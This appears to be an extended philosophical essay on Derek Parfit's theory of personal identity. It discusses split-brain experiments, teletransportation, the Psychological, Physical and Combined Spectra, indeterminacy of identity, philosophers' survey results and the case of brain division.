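In *Unifying control over the body* (2018), Volz, Hillyard, Gazzaniga and colleagues argued that two separate streams could produce the same results. The patients had lived with disconnected hemispheres for many years before these tests, so one hemisphere might have learned to cue the other through eye or face movements too small for an observer to notice. Psychologists call this cross-cueing, and it is sometimes easy to see. Schechter describes how a patient might trace the letters of "CAT" with a left finger on the back of his right hand, so that his left hemisphere can feel a word that only his right hemisphere has received.

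An older experiment shows how cross-cueing can produce a correct spoken answer. A patient, LB, could name any number from 2 to 9 shown on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He said that he counted silently until one of the numbers stood out. When there were only two possible numbers, LB and another patient took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to name one on the left than one on the right. Volz and colleagues object that Pinto and colleagues did not report reaction times for their experiments with spoken answers, which might have revealed similar delays. In the experiment on location, reaction times for the two hands did not differ significantly. But either hemisphere can control either hand for simple pointing, so the information may not have had to cross between hemispheres.

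The two groups also describe the results differently. Pinto and colleagues report that patients could identify items anywhere in the visual field, whatever kind of response they gave. Volz and colleagues say that a patient could locate an item, but not identify it, when he had to respond with the hemisphere that had not received it. They would expect this if small movements can signal where an item is more easily than what it is.

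The confidence ratings may not be reliable either. *Visual integration across fixation* describes two further experiments with DDC, one of the patients in the 2017 research. He was very poor at judging whether items on opposite sides matched, but was very confident in his answers. When a task forced him to work slowly and step by step, he could combine information from the two sides. This suggests that he can integrate the two sides deliberately, and that he may not notice when he fails.

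### The case for two streams

Volz and colleagues also cite experiments in which split-brain patients did better than people with intact brains. Patients could remember two sequences of patterns, one on each side, which the comparison group could not do. In another study, patients found a target among other items roughly twice as fast when the items were spread across both sides of the screen as when they filled one side. People with an intact corpus callosum were no faster when the items were spread out. The patients' two hemispheres seem to have searched independently.

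But two independent searches need not both be conscious, since, as De Haan and colleagues point out, many unconscious processes run side by side in a healthy brain. The brain also still combines some information from opposite sides of the screen after the operation. Most patients cannot compare shapes across the middle, but they can tell whether two lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, and see motion between a dot on the left and a dot that follows it on the right.

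In a joint review, Pinto, Volz, Schechter, the philosopher Tim Bayne and others concluded that the evidence could not settle whether a patient's consciousness is divided. They proposed an experiment in which a patient would choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining something. Researchers would use brain scans to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres regularly made unrelated choices, this would be strong evidence against a single mind.

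The newest results support the older picture. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients with a completely severed corpus callosum and one, BT, who had about a centimetre left at the back. According to UC Santa Barbara, where several of the researchers work, BT's surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming congested.

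In one task, a researcher touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to show the place on the same hand or the corresponding place on the other hand. In another, patients said how many fingers a researcher was holding up to one side.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Months since surgery | Touch: same hand | Touch: other hand | Fingers: right side | Fingers: left side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
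| BT | About 1 cm left | 70 to 87 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| NR | Fully cut | 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 34 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 26 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | No result | No result |

When a researcher put an object in TJ's left hand, she said she felt nothing there. Yet she could locate touches on that hand perfectly as long as she responded with the same hand. She made only 4 of 12 gestures correctly with her left hand when someone described them, but she copied all 9 that someone showed her.

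Bekir and colleagues conclude that their patients with a full cut show no sign of the unified responding that Pinto and colleagues found. The pattern is clear, but many of the results rest on very few trials, partly because the researchers stopped some tasks early to spare the patients frustration. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, which counted as a failure only because it narrowly missed statistical significance. He also copied block patterns and followed spoken instructions well with either hand. These patients had lived with the full cut for less than three years, while the patients in the 2017 experiments had lived with it for many, so both teams may have described their own patients correctly.

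BT is in some ways the more surprising case, because he showed no disconnection in any task, although the researchers had expected his remaining fibres to carry only visual information. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* also reports brain scans showing full integration between his hemispheres. Bekir and colleagues mention an earlier patient, JKN, who may have had even fewer fibres left and who could combine some kinds of information but not others, which suggests that unity may not be all or nothing. It is also unclear whether a few fibres are enough to preserve unity, because BT's had about six years to take over new functions, and nobody had tested him soon after the operation.

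### What kind of unity the experiments measure

All of these tests measure what patients can report, compare or do. In *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, Schechter and Bayne (2021) distinguish the unity of an agent from the unity of experience. A patient might control his body as a single agent even if his experiences of the left and right sides did not occur together. Schechter and Bayne argue that the 2017 results do not clearly establish even unity of agency, and are hard to reconcile with complete unity of experience.

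Parfit's argument is about the second kind. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a split-brain patient might be one agent who experiences an unintegrated stream of information, like someone watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. If so, there would be one subject, but an Ego Theorist would still have to explain why that subject can compare two colours on the left but not a colour on the left with one on the right. The explanation would again have to mention how the brain connects the information.

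The split-brain results would help Parfit less if all of a patient's experiences occurred together and only his ability to use them was divided. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* lists several philosophers who have defended this view, including Bayne and David Chalmers. Some theories of consciousness allow it. According to Recurrent Processing Theory, for instance, being conscious of something doesn't depend on being able to report it. Integrated Information Theory, by contrast, implies that consciousness divides when the parts of a system exchange much less information with each other than each part exchanges within itself.

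No behavioural test can easily decide between these views, because a patient with one whole experience that he cannot report as a whole may behave just like a patient with two experiences. But in Parfit's imaginary case, a patient with one experience would have to be aware of red and blue together while sincerely writing, with both hands, that he sees only one colour. Parfit's own description of the case seems simpler. It remains uncertain how to describe actual patients, which matters because Parfit calls the Bundle Theory as much a scientific conclusion as a philosophical one.

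### How many minds and how many persons

Parfit's second step, that there is only one person, has prominent supporters. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay believed this even though one of his own experiments looked like a conversation between two people. He and a co-author showed a digit on the left to a patient known as Joe. Joe guessed the digit aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he said the right number. De Haan and colleagues note that this could be two agents communicating or one agent who knows the answer but has trouble saying it. The philosopher James Moor also defended the one-person view in 1982, partly because of the practical consequences of counting two people.

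In 1971, Thomas Nagel considered the possible answers to how many minds a split-brain patient has and rejected them all. A patient does not seem to have just one mind, because he can respond to two things at once without connecting them. He does not seem to have two either, because he behaves like anyone else in daily life. It is also implausible that he usually has one mind and gains a second only during experiments. According to Salisbury's *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective* (2023), Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits the case, although our ordinary idea of a person requires a whole number.

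Schechter thinks the puzzle arises because we believe that a split-brain patient has two minds, that he is one person, and that each person has exactly one mind. These beliefs cannot all be true. Most philosophers reject one of the first two, but Schechter rejects the third. She argues that at least some patients contain two thinkers, which she calls R and L after the hemispheres, and that these thinkers are parts of one person. She does not claim this about every patient, since some show much less separation than others.

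Schechter counts a split-brain patient as one person because R and L cannot tell themselves apart. Her blog post *The Capacity for Self-Distinction* observes that L, which does the talking, says "I" about everything the patient does. L may say "I didn't mean to do that" about something the left hand has done, but never says that somebody else did it. Schechter explains this by the fact that R and L share a body, though it could also be taken as evidence that there is no second thinker. We ordinarily distinguish ourselves from others because each of us feels and directly moves only one body, and for R and L it is the same one, so they cannot treat each other as separate people. Schechter says that R can no more feel embarrassed in front of L than she can in front of her own left hand.

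This gives Parfit some support for his second step but complicates his fifth. He thinks it implausible that there should be subjects of experiences that are not persons, and Schechter argues that many split-brain patients have two such subjects. An Ego Theorist might welcome this, but Schechter's two subjects, R and L, are much more like two bundles than two souls. They are systems of mental states that depend largely on different hemispheres, and she identifies them by how directly those states interact.

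Bayne rejects the first step. According to Salisbury, Bayne thinks that a patient is one subject and that all the experiences a subject has at one time must be unified. In his model, a patient has a single stream of consciousness that switches between the hemispheres, so Parfit's patient would be conscious of red at one moment and of blue at another. This would keep the subject's experience unified. But if both hands are writing at the same time, one of them must be writing a sensible answer about a colour the patient is not conscious of at that moment. Salisbury thinks that the model fails and that Schechter's account fits the evidence much better.

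Salisbury defends a different possibility, called partial unity. Suppose the patient is anxious during the test. His anxiety might occur together with his seeing red, and also with his seeing blue, although the red and the blue do not occur together. His experiences would then form neither one complete stream nor two separate ones. Salisbury thinks there may be no definite whole number of minds in such cases, and that it can be useful to count one for some purposes and two for others.

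Many philosophers find partial unity hard to conceive because nobody can imagine having such an experience. Suppose red and blue are each experienced together with the same anxiety, but not with each other. Someone who tries to imagine all three at once has already put the red and the blue together. Her failure shows only that she cannot imagine the whole case from a single point of view, as we should expect if the case does not have one. Parfit's explanation of unity can also allow for partial unity, since there would be one state of awareness of red and anxiety, and another of blue and the same anxiety. An Ego Theorist who explains the unity of each pair by a separate subject would have to say that two subjects were having one and the same feeling.

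Parfit says that the number of persons in a split-brain case is, in a sense, "none", and a few pages later he says that only one person is involved. The two statements are compatible if "none" is the number of separately existing Egos and "one" is the number of persons in the ordinary sense. But on that reading, "none" would also be the answer for a patient who has not had the operation, so it isn't specific to split brains.

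Polcyn (2011) argues in *Split Brains* that Parfit's preferred view of persons does not determine how many persons there are after the operation. This seems right, because the Bundle Theory uses one relation to explain unity at a time and others to explain unity over a life. If we count by states of awareness, the patient in front of the screen counts as two people. If we count by the causal links that make up a life, he is more plausibly one, since both streams continue the same past and will influence the same future. A Bundle Theorist can still ask which way of counting to use, but the answer would not add a fact about the patient's experiences. Parfit's claim in his second step that there is only one person therefore relies on our ordinary way of counting people, and an Ego Theorist who counts two has not yet contradicted the experimental results.

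## Whether survival must have a yes-or-no answer

Parfit argues that the question of whether I will survive need not have a yes-or-no answer. This is much harder to accept than the Bundle Theorist's claim that the number of persons in a split-brain case depends partly on how we choose to count. If someone will wake up in pain tomorrow, it seems that this person must be either me or somebody else, whatever anyone calls him. Parfit argues against this belief using a story about a machine and then three ranges of imaginary operations.

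### The Teletransporter

In the story, Parfit is nervous about travelling to Mars, but his wife has often made the trip and there is nothing wrong with her. He enters a cubicle on Earth and presses a green button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, and a radio signal carries the record to Mars in three minutes. A machine there builds a Replica out of new matter. About an hour after Parfit pressed the button, a man wakes up on Mars who remembers pressing it and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave.

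Some readers think this is just a fast way of travelling. Others think that the traveller dies and someone exactly like him takes over his life. The end of the story seems to support the second view. After several years of these journeys, Parfit presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner can record him without destroying him, and that he will soon be able to talk to himself on Mars. But the scanner has damaged his heart, and he will probably die within a few days. Over the intercom, his Replica promises to look after his children and finish the book he is writing. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case, because his life on Earth is now a short branch beside a main line that continues on Mars.

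The Branch-Line Case clearly involves two people, since the man on Mars feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself. The machine on Mars makes the Replica in the same way whether or not the scanner destroys the original, so one might infer that the Replica is not Parfit in either case. Whether this follows depends on what personal identity requires.

Under Parfit's Physical Criterion, a person continues to exist if enough of his brain survives to be the brain of a living person. Under the Psychological Criterion, he continues to exist if someone is psychologically continuous with him. Both criteria also require that no other person be related to the original in the same way. So someone who accepts the Psychological Criterion can say that the Replica is Parfit if the scanner destroys the original, but deny it if the original is still alive on Earth.

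The Physical Criterion implies that teletransportation kills people. The Psychological Criterion implies this only if the continuity must have its normal cause, a surviving brain. If any reliable cause will do, the traveller survives. Parfit prefers this version, and compares the machine to an artificial eye. Suppose a lens and a tiny computer sent the right signals along a blind woman's optic nerve, so that her visual experiences again matched what was in front of her. We might hesitate to call this seeing, but it would be just as good as seeing.

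Parfit does not think much depends on choosing between these criteria. Once we know how the machine produced the man on Mars, he thinks the question of whether the traveller has arrived is empty, like the question of whether the club that started meeting again is the same club. The Branch-Line Case is different, because there is a real difference between the man on Earth feeling a certain pain and the man on Mars feeling it.

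The American philosopher W. V. Quine distrusted the use of science fiction in philosophy. He thought that our words have only the force that our past needs have given them, and we have never needed words for cases such as people being transmitted by radio. Parfit replies that this criticism might be fair if we had no reaction to these stories, but most of us react strongly, and our reactions are about ourselves rather than about words. This is a good reply if the stories are meant only to reveal what people believe. To show that those beliefs are false, Parfit needs an argument, and he builds one from series of cases in which each case differs only slightly from the one before.

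### Becoming Napoleon

The idea for the first range came from Bernard Williams, whose *The Self and the Future* (1970) describes one operation in two ways that lead to opposite conclusions. A Pomona College class handout of the same name tabulates the first description. Two people, A and B, are about to undergo an operation that will give each body the other's memories and character. Afterwards, an experimenter will give money to one of the resulting people and torture the other. Before the operation, A asks for the money to go to whoever has B's body and the torture to whoever has A's, and B asks for the opposite. Suppose the experimenter does as A asked. The person with B's body remembers making that request and is delighted. The person with A's body remembers asking for the opposite. It looks as if A and B have exchanged bodies.

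Williams then described what happens to A alone. A is told that he will be tortured tomorrow, but that he will lose all his memories first. This does not comfort him, and neither does hearing that his character will also change, that he will acquire false memories, and finally that these memories will fit the life of a real person called B. A seems to have every reason to remain afraid, although the last step leaves his body and mind in the same state as the supposed exchange of bodies did.

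In Parfit's simpler version, a callous surgeon is about to operate on him while he is conscious and in pain, and will flip three switches. One will wipe out Parfit's memories, another will make him believe he is Napoleon, with apparent memories of reviewing the Imperial Guard, and the last will give him Napoleon's character. None of these changes seems a reason to expect the pain to stop. A man in agony might not even notice his memories had gone, since he would not be trying to recall anything, and Napoleon's fortitude might at most make the pain a little easier to bear.

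A defender of the Psychological Criterion could point out that someone who stays conscious keeps one kind of continuity, because he always remembers the last few moments. Parfit therefore adds a moment of unconsciousness just after the amnesia. The defender could also object that the story assumes its conclusion by calling the sufferer "Parfit" throughout. Perhaps the original person ceased to exist halfway through, and a new person felt the rest of the agony. Parfit thinks Williams would reply that this is so hard to believe that anyone who proposes it must give an argument for it.

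So far the story supports Williams's conclusion that a person continues to exist as long as his brain survives and supports consciousness. Parfit then imagines a great many switches instead of three, and calls the range of cases the Psychological Spectrum. At the near end, the surgeon does nothing. In the next case, the patient loses a few memories, gains a few of Napoleon's, and becomes slightly more bad-tempered. At the far end, the surgeon flips every switch, and the person who wakes up is wholly like Napoleon.

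One could believe three things about a range like this. The patient might survive in every case. There might be a sharp line, so that he survives if the surgeon flips a certain number of switches and dies if the surgeon flips one more. Or there might be cases in the middle where the question of whether he survives has no answer. A sharp line is hard to accept, because losing a few more memories doesn't seem enough to kill anyone. It is also hard to believe that the question has no answer, especially for a patient who knows that someone will wake up in agony. The easiest conclusion is that he survives in every case, even with Napoleon's mind.

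### Replacing the cells

In each case of the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace some of the cells in Parfit's brain and body with exact duplicates, so his matter changes but his mind stays the same. They replace 1% of the cells at the near end, 50% in the middle, and 99% near the far end. Replacing all of them destroys his brain and body and makes a Replica, as the Teletransporter did. By 1984, surgeons had transplanted pieces of brain tissue from one mammal to another, so the first few cases were close to being real.

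The surgeons replace the cells in a single operation, whereas replacement in a living body, or in Reid's warship, is slow. In the last case, there is a time when neither the old body nor the new one exists.

Anyone who thinks that the Replica would be a different person has a problem with the cases in between. Replacing 1% of someone's cells would not kill him. If replacing all of them would, and if there is always a yes-or-no answer, there must be a critical percentage beyond which he would die. In Parfit's example, a person would survive if the surgeons replaced 49% of his cells, but not if they replaced just a few more. The same problem arises if only one crucial part of the brain matters, because the surgeons could replace different percentages of that part.

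Experiments could not settle where the line was. A volunteer might offer to have half his cells replaced and report what happened. But whoever woke up would have the volunteer's memories and would be inclined to say that he had survived, whether or not he had. Here, too, most people find it easiest to say that the patient survives in every case. That would mean that psychological continuity is enough for survival, even without the original brain. The Psychological Spectrum seemed to show that keeping the original brain is also enough, even without psychological continuity.

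One could accept both results by holding that a person survives as long as he keeps either his brain or his psychology. Parfit thinks this position is coherent, and he designed the remaining range of cases partly to test it.

### Becoming Greta Garbo

In the Combined Spectrum, each successive operation replaces more of Parfit's cells with cells that match a complete record of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of 30. After the smallest operation, a man wakes up who has nearly all of Parfit's memories, but whose eyes look a little more like Garbo's and who, unlike Parfit, enjoys acting. Near the far end, a woman wakes up who is just like Garbo except for a few of Parfit's cells, habits and apparent memories. At the far end, scientists destroy Parfit's brain and body and make a Replica of Garbo out of new matter.

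| Range of cases | What changes | What lasts to the far end | Could Parfit survive in every case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological Spectrum | Memories, beliefs and character | His brain and body | Yes, if a living brain is enough |
| Physical Spectrum | The cells | His memories, beliefs and character | Yes, if psychological continuity is enough |
| Combined Spectrum | Both | Nothing | No |

The woman at the far end of the Combined Spectrum has no connection with Parfit. If scientists burned a man's body and then made a copy of somebody else, nobody would say that he had survived. So we can no longer say that Parfit survives in every case. Either there is a sharp line somewhere between the cases where he survives and those where he doesn't, or in some cases the question of whether he survives has no answer.

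Parfit thinks the question of whether someone survives need not have a yes-or-no answer. Pomona College's *The Combined Spectrum* (2023), a set of teaching notes, compares this to mixing paint. If someone adds yellow to red paint a drop at a time, the paint eventually becomes orange, but some of the mixtures along the way are neither definitely red nor definitely not red. Anyone who knows the exact proportions of red and yellow knows everything about the mixture. Similarly, Parfit thinks that someone who knew how many of his cells remained, and which of his memories and traits, would know everything about a middle case. Whether the person who woke up would be Parfit is then an empty question.

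All this assumes that a person's psychology depends on his brain. If it depended on an Ego that was either wholly present or gone, his memories and character would vanish all at once, and the operations might reveal a sharp line. Parfit thinks the evidence about the brain counts against this.

### Why Parfit links determinacy to Egos

Some people reject Egos but still think there must always be a yes-or-no answer about survival. Parfit thinks the Combined Spectrum shows that they cannot hold both views. Neighbouring cases in the spectrum differ by only a few cells and perhaps one memory. If a person consists only of a brain, a body and a series of experiences, it is hard to see why Parfit would wake up in one case and someone else would wake up in the next.

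Parfit raises the same difficulty for the Further Fact View. Its supporters must explain why the further fact holds in one case but not in the next. An Ego would explain the difference, since it might be present in one case and absent in the other. Parfit concludes that if we give up Egos, we should also give up the further fact and the belief that identity is always determinate. Someone could believe in Egos and still deny that their existence is all or nothing, but Parfit thinks few people would.

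### A line that nobody could find

An Ego Theorist can accept that there is a sharp line in the Combined Spectrum. Parfit objects that the difference between life and death cannot consist in a few cells and a memory, and that no one could ever have evidence of where the line is.

The complaint about a few cells has little force against someone like Swinburne, who thinks that survival consists in the presence of a soul, not in having a certain number of cells. On his view, replacing a few more cells might cause the soul to leave. Small causes often have large effects. One more turn of a screw can break a pane of glass, even though being broken does not consist in a turn of a screw. The complaint is much stronger against people who don't believe in Egos, because they have no large effect to point to.

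The lack of evidence is a more serious problem for the Ego Theorist. If the soul carried a person's memories and character, these would change suddenly when it left, and everything we know about the brain suggests that they would not. If the soul's departure had no detectable effect, Swinburne could only reply that humans are not omniscient, which gives us no reason to believe in the line.

*The Further Fact View of Personal Identity* also argues that a sharp line in the Combined Spectrum is plausible. According to the dissertation, what matters in survival is continuing to be conscious or recovering consciousness. This makes survival look like a yes-or-no matter, since a patient either wakes from an anaesthetic or does not. But someone wakes in every case in the Combined Spectrum, so the presence of a conscious person does not establish whether that person is the one who went to sleep.

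The epistemic theory of vagueness offers a better defence of the line, without mentioning souls. On this theory, even ordinary vague words have exact boundaries, which we cannot know. For example, there is a precise number of grains that makes a heap. People's use of the word "heap" fixes this number, but in such a complicated way that slightly different use would have fixed a different one. So even someone who guessed the right number would not know it. In PhilPapers' 2020 poll of professional philosophers (*Survey Results*), 24% accepted or leaned towards the epistemic theory, and 52% favoured the view that vagueness comes from language.

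If the epistemic theory is true, there is a sharp line in the Combined Spectrum whether or not there are Egos. Parfit would then be wrong to think that only a separately existing self could make identity determinate. He asks what could make the difference between cases on either side of such a line, and the way we use words like "person" and "same" would make it. This seems a good objection to that part of his argument.

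But such a line would not give people what they wanted. Parfit considers a related proposal, that we should avoid indeterminacy by deciding where to draw the line. He replies that it would be irrational to regard an operation on one side as being as good as ordinary survival, and an almost identical operation on the other side as being as bad as death. A defender of the epistemic theory thinks that the line already exists and that we don't get to choose it. Even so, if its position depends only on how people happen to use a word, it is strange for a patient to fear crossing it.

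### The paradox of the heap

The argument might seem to use the same trick as the old puzzle about heaps. If removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, we can remove grains one at a time until only one is left, and we will have to call it a heap. We know this conclusion is false, so perhaps we should also distrust arguments that proceed by small changes to a person.

Parfit does not claim to solve the paradox, but he points out that we don't worry about borderline heaps. Nobody thinks there must be a hidden truth about whether sixteen grains make a heap, and if we needed an answer, we could decide that ten grains make a heap and nine do not. Most of us refuse to treat our own survival this way, so the paradox seems to threaten something important when it is applied to persons rather than heaps.

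The objection shows what is wrong with the claim that the patient survives everywhere in the Psychological Spectrum, because that claim relied on the principle that no small change can end a life. It does less damage to Parfit's use of the Combined Spectrum, where he agrees that the principle leads to a false conclusion. A critic who says that persons, like heaps, have borderline cases has accepted what Parfit set out to prove. Someone who believes that identity is always determinate needs to explain why persons are not like heaps.

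### Nobody can be partly in pain on my behalf

Williams argued that persons are not like heaps. If someone will be in agony tomorrow, a patient can try to imagine feeling that agony or suppose that somebody else will feel it, but there seems to be nothing in between for him to imagine. Parfit himself observes that a person can be half-conscious, but if the person who wakes up is fully conscious, he cannot be half you.

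Notes from Pomona College give a short version of the argument from the end of Williams's paper. Suppose it could be indeterminate whether I am the same person as someone called Q, who sees a white room. Then it would be indeterminate whether I see a white room. But that cannot be indeterminate, so it must be determinate whether I am Q. The notes follow Parfit's reasoning about the Combined Spectrum but offer no answer to this argument, and they raise the question of whether to believe in immaterial souls after all.

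A Bundle Theorist should accept that it can be indeterminate whether I see the room. Somebody definitely sees it, and the view is not blurred or partial, but it is unsettled whether to call that person me. Similarly, suppose a football club breaks up, a doubtful successor wins a cup, and a fan of the old club asks whether his team has won. Somebody has certainly won the cup outright, but there may be no answer to the fan's question.

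This answers the argument, but it does not make Parfit's view easier to believe. When I imagine seeing a white room, I imagine it from the inside, and I automatically take the person seeing it to be me. I can therefore imagine only two outcomes, that the person is me or that it is someone else, even though these may not be two different possibilities. Parfit admits it seems incredible that a patient could know exactly what was going to happen without knowing whether he would be the one in agony.

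### Whether identity can be indeterminate at all

The British philosopher Gareth Evans offered a general argument that identity is never indeterminate. Applied to the Combined Spectrum, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that it is indeterminate whether Parfit is the person who wakes up.
2. Then something is true of the person who wakes up, namely that it is indeterminate whether Parfit is that person.
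3. This is not true of Parfit, because it is not indeterminate whether Parfit is Parfit.
4. If something is true of one person and not of another, they are two different people.
5. So Parfit is not the person who wakes up, and the question had an answer after all.

The argument depends on the phrase "the person who wakes up" picking out a definite individual. Suppose that Ann is standing in a doorway, neither clearly in the room nor clearly outside it, and that she is taller than everyone inside. It is then indeterminate whether Ann is the tallest person in the room. The fact that she is definitely Ann does not show that she isn't, because it is unsettled whom "the tallest person in the room" refers to. Similarly, it might be indeterminate whether "the person who wakes up" refers to someone born decades ago or to someone whose life began in the operating theatre. This reply fits Parfit's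 claim that we are choosing between descriptions, but it has the drawback of seeming to imply that both candidates are lying in the same hospital bed.

Parfit says only that he thinks other philosophers have answered Evans, then considers what would follow if they had not. To avoid contradiction, we would then have to extend our criterion of identity to cover the middle cases by drawing an arbitrary line. He regards this as a tidier version of his own view, because such a line could not matter in itself.

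Evans's argument is also of little use to an Ego Theorist, because it isn't specific to persons. If it works, it also shows that there is always an answer to whether two clubs are the same. Some philosophers hold the similarly strict view that we cannot refer to a thing unless its identity is settled in every conceivable case. Parfit points out that on this view there is no such nation as France.

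### How philosophers vote

In the 2020 poll, the latest in the PhilPapers series, 35% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation into new matter, and 40% thought that the person dies. On personal identity, 44% favoured a psychological view, 19% a biological view and 15% the further-fact view. The survey was completed by 1,785 philosophers, about 23% of those invited.

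More respondents favoured a psychological view than thought people survive the Teletransporter. This suggests that a fair number of them either think psychological continuity needs its normal cause or were reluctant to apply their theory to the machine. Respondents were more pessimistic about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, which 27% thought a person would survive and 54% thought would be death.

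The figure closest to Parfit's own position is much smaller. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post about the results, reports that 7% said there was no fact of the matter about teletransportation. This probably understates support for indeterminacy, since the survey had no question about the middle of the Combined Spectrum, and someone could think teletransportation is clearly survival, or clearly death, and still think there is no answer there.

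The even split is weak evidence for Parfit's view that the question can be empty. Philosophers in the same survey also disagreed about whether God exists, and hardly anyone thinks that question is empty. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* mentions that disagreement about teletransportation could show that there are no facts about personal identity for our judgments to track, or only that thought experiments are a poor way to gather those judgments.

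## What happens when one person becomes two

In 1967 the British philosopher David Wiggins described a case in which surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a different body. Two people wake up, and both seem to remember his life. It is hard to say whether the man survives because too much of him is left, unlike in the middle of the Combined Spectrum, where the difficulty is that so little of Parfit remains. Parfit credits Wiggins with the first long discussion of the case and bases one of his main arguments about survival on it.

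Parfit approaches division through operations that most people would expect to survive. Suppose that his body is dying, and that his identical twin has a healthy body but a fatally damaged brain. If surgeons moved Parfit's whole brain into his twin's body, and someone woke up there with Parfit's memories and character, it would be natural to say that Parfit had received a new body, much as other patients receive a new heart. People also survive with half a brain after a stroke or an injury has disabled the other half. So Parfit would presumably survive if surgeons destroyed one half of his brain and successfully transplanted the other, which he calls the Single Case. In the Double Case, surgeons transplant both halves, each into a different body just like his. Philosophers often call the resulting people Lefty and Righty. Each of them has half of Parfit's brain and is fully psychologically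 continuous with him.

The story assumes that either half of the brain could support a complete mental life, which may be true of very few people or of none. It also assumes that surgeons could divide the lower brain without damaging it, which will probably never be possible. Parfit treats these as merely technical obstacles. He thinks the only deep obstacle would be if one stream of consciousness could not become two, and he takes the split-brain patients to show that it can. Recent disputes about those patients make this less certain than it seemed in 1984. But once the two halves are in separate heads, with no nerves between them, it is hard to see how there could still be a single stream.

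### Why he cannot be both

The obvious answer is that Parfit survives as both Lefty and Righty, but this leads to a contradiction:

1. Suppose that Parfit is Lefty and that Parfit is also Righty.
2. If Parfit is Lefty, then Lefty is Parfit.
3. If Lefty is Parfit, and Parfit is Righty, then Lefty is Righty.
4. But Lefty and Righty are two different people.
5. So Parfit cannot be both of them.

One could reject the fourth step and say Lefty and Righty are one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit does not dismiss this idea, because he thinks one person could have a divided mind for a while. He imagines that he can disconnect his hemispheres by raising an eyebrow. With fifteen minutes left in a physics exam, he divides his mind for ten minutes, tries a different calculation in each half, then reunites his mind to write up the better result. It would be strange to say that two new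 people had come into existence and died during the exam.

But Lefty and Righty never reunite. They could live on opposite sides of the world, change in appearance, and meet years later on a tennis court without recognising each other. We would then have to say that one person was playing against himself while believing his opponent was a stranger. Parfit thinks this stretches the concept of a person too far.

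Parfit also considers whether Lefty and Righty together might make up one person, himself, as the three crowns of the papal tiara together make up one crown. But if they fought a duel, there would be a third person fighting on both sides, and if one of them died, we might have to call the death both a murder and a suicide. David Lewis instead avoids the contradiction by saying that two people shared the body even before the operation.

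Another suggestion, which sounds natural, is that Lefty and Righty used to be the same person but are now two. *Parfit on Division* criticizes Parfit for only hinting at objections to this. The suggestion requires an unusual kind of identity that can hold at one time and fail at another. With ordinary identity, if Lefty was Parfit, whatever happens to Lefty happens to Parfit, and the same is true of Righty. So if Lefty becomes a novelist and Righty doesn't, Parfit would both become a novelist and not become one.

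If Parfit is not both people, he might be just one of them. But the two halves of his brain are exactly similar, and so are the operations, so it seems nothing could make him Lefty rather than Righty. The remaining possibility is that he is neither, and no longer exists. Parfit finds this hard to accept too, and asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He would have survived if just one transplant had worked.

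A Bundle Theorist can call this another empty question. Parfit compares it to asking whether the French Socialist Party survived when it split in two in 1881. Anyone who knows that there will be two people, each with half of Parfit's brain and all of his psychology, knows everything about the outcome. Parfit still thinks the best description is that neither person is him, since saying that both are him is contradictory and choosing one is arbitrary.

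*Parfit on Division* objects that logic doesn't force this answer on us. Our present rules for using the word "same" may not settle what has happened to the patient, and the paper recommends leaving the question open until someone gives a good reason to decide it. This seems reasonable, and it would do little harm to Parfit's larger argument. If it is unsettled whether the patient survives, but clear that the operation gives him what he wanted from survival, then what he wanted was not identity.

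### The Ego Theorist's answer

Someone who believes in souls can treat the possible answers as real alternatives. According to Garrett's *Johnston on Fission* (2004), Swinburne allows that the patient might survive as only one of the two people. The patient's soul would wake up in that person's body, and the other person would be somebody new who falsely believed he had lived the patient's life.

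There would be no reason for the soul to go left rather than right. Parfit does not think this refutes the view, because the soul might go one way at random, as some physicists believe fundamental particles do. The answer also makes it meaningful for the patient to wonder how likely he is to wake up as Lefty. But nobody could ever find out which way the soul had gone. If Parfit woke up as Lefty, he would be convinced that he had survived, but he would know that Righty was equally convinced, and he could not rule out that his own belief was the false one.

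An Ego Theorist must also explain where the second subject comes from. If Parfit's soul wakes up in Lefty's body, Righty must have a soul too, because he also talks and feels pain. It cannot be half of the original soul, at least if souls are indivisible, as Descartes thought. Perhaps a new soul appears, or God creates one, whenever a brain can support consciousness but has no soul. Dualists already need to explain how ordinary human beings acquire souls, so this explanation is not invented just for this case.

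But Righty's soul would begin its existence in middle age, with a settled character and apparent memories of decades it did not live through, all of which must have come from half of a brain. If a new soul can take over half a brain so smoothly in the Double Case, one could presumably do the same in the Single Case, or on both sides in the Double Case. Parfit therefore thinks that the harder problem for believers in souls is whether the patient survives at all. They could escape it by predicting that only the person who received the original soul would have the patient's memories and character. This prediction could be tested, but what we know about how memory depends on the brain makes it very unlikely to come true.

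### The argument that identity is not what matters

To say that something matters in survival, in the sense Parfit intends here, is to say that it gives people a reason for special concern about a future life, whether that life will be good or bad. Most people assume that identity does this. Parfit argues from the two operations that they are wrong:

1. In the Single Case, the patient survives, so his relation to the person who wakes up contains everything that matters in survival.
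2. In the Double Case, his relation to Lefty is in itself exactly the same.
3. So his relation to Lefty still contains everything that matters.
4. But in the Double Case, the patient is not Lefty.
5. So identity is not what matters.

Parfit argues that the patient's absence in the Double Case is not a real loss, because it consists only in the fact that the other transplant also worked. He imagines a community in which every couple has exactly two children, always twins, and a child without a sibling suffers psychological damage. People there believe that it is very important for every child to have a twin. Then some couples have triplets. None of these children has a twin, but it would be silly for the parents to be upset, because what mattered was having at least one sibling.

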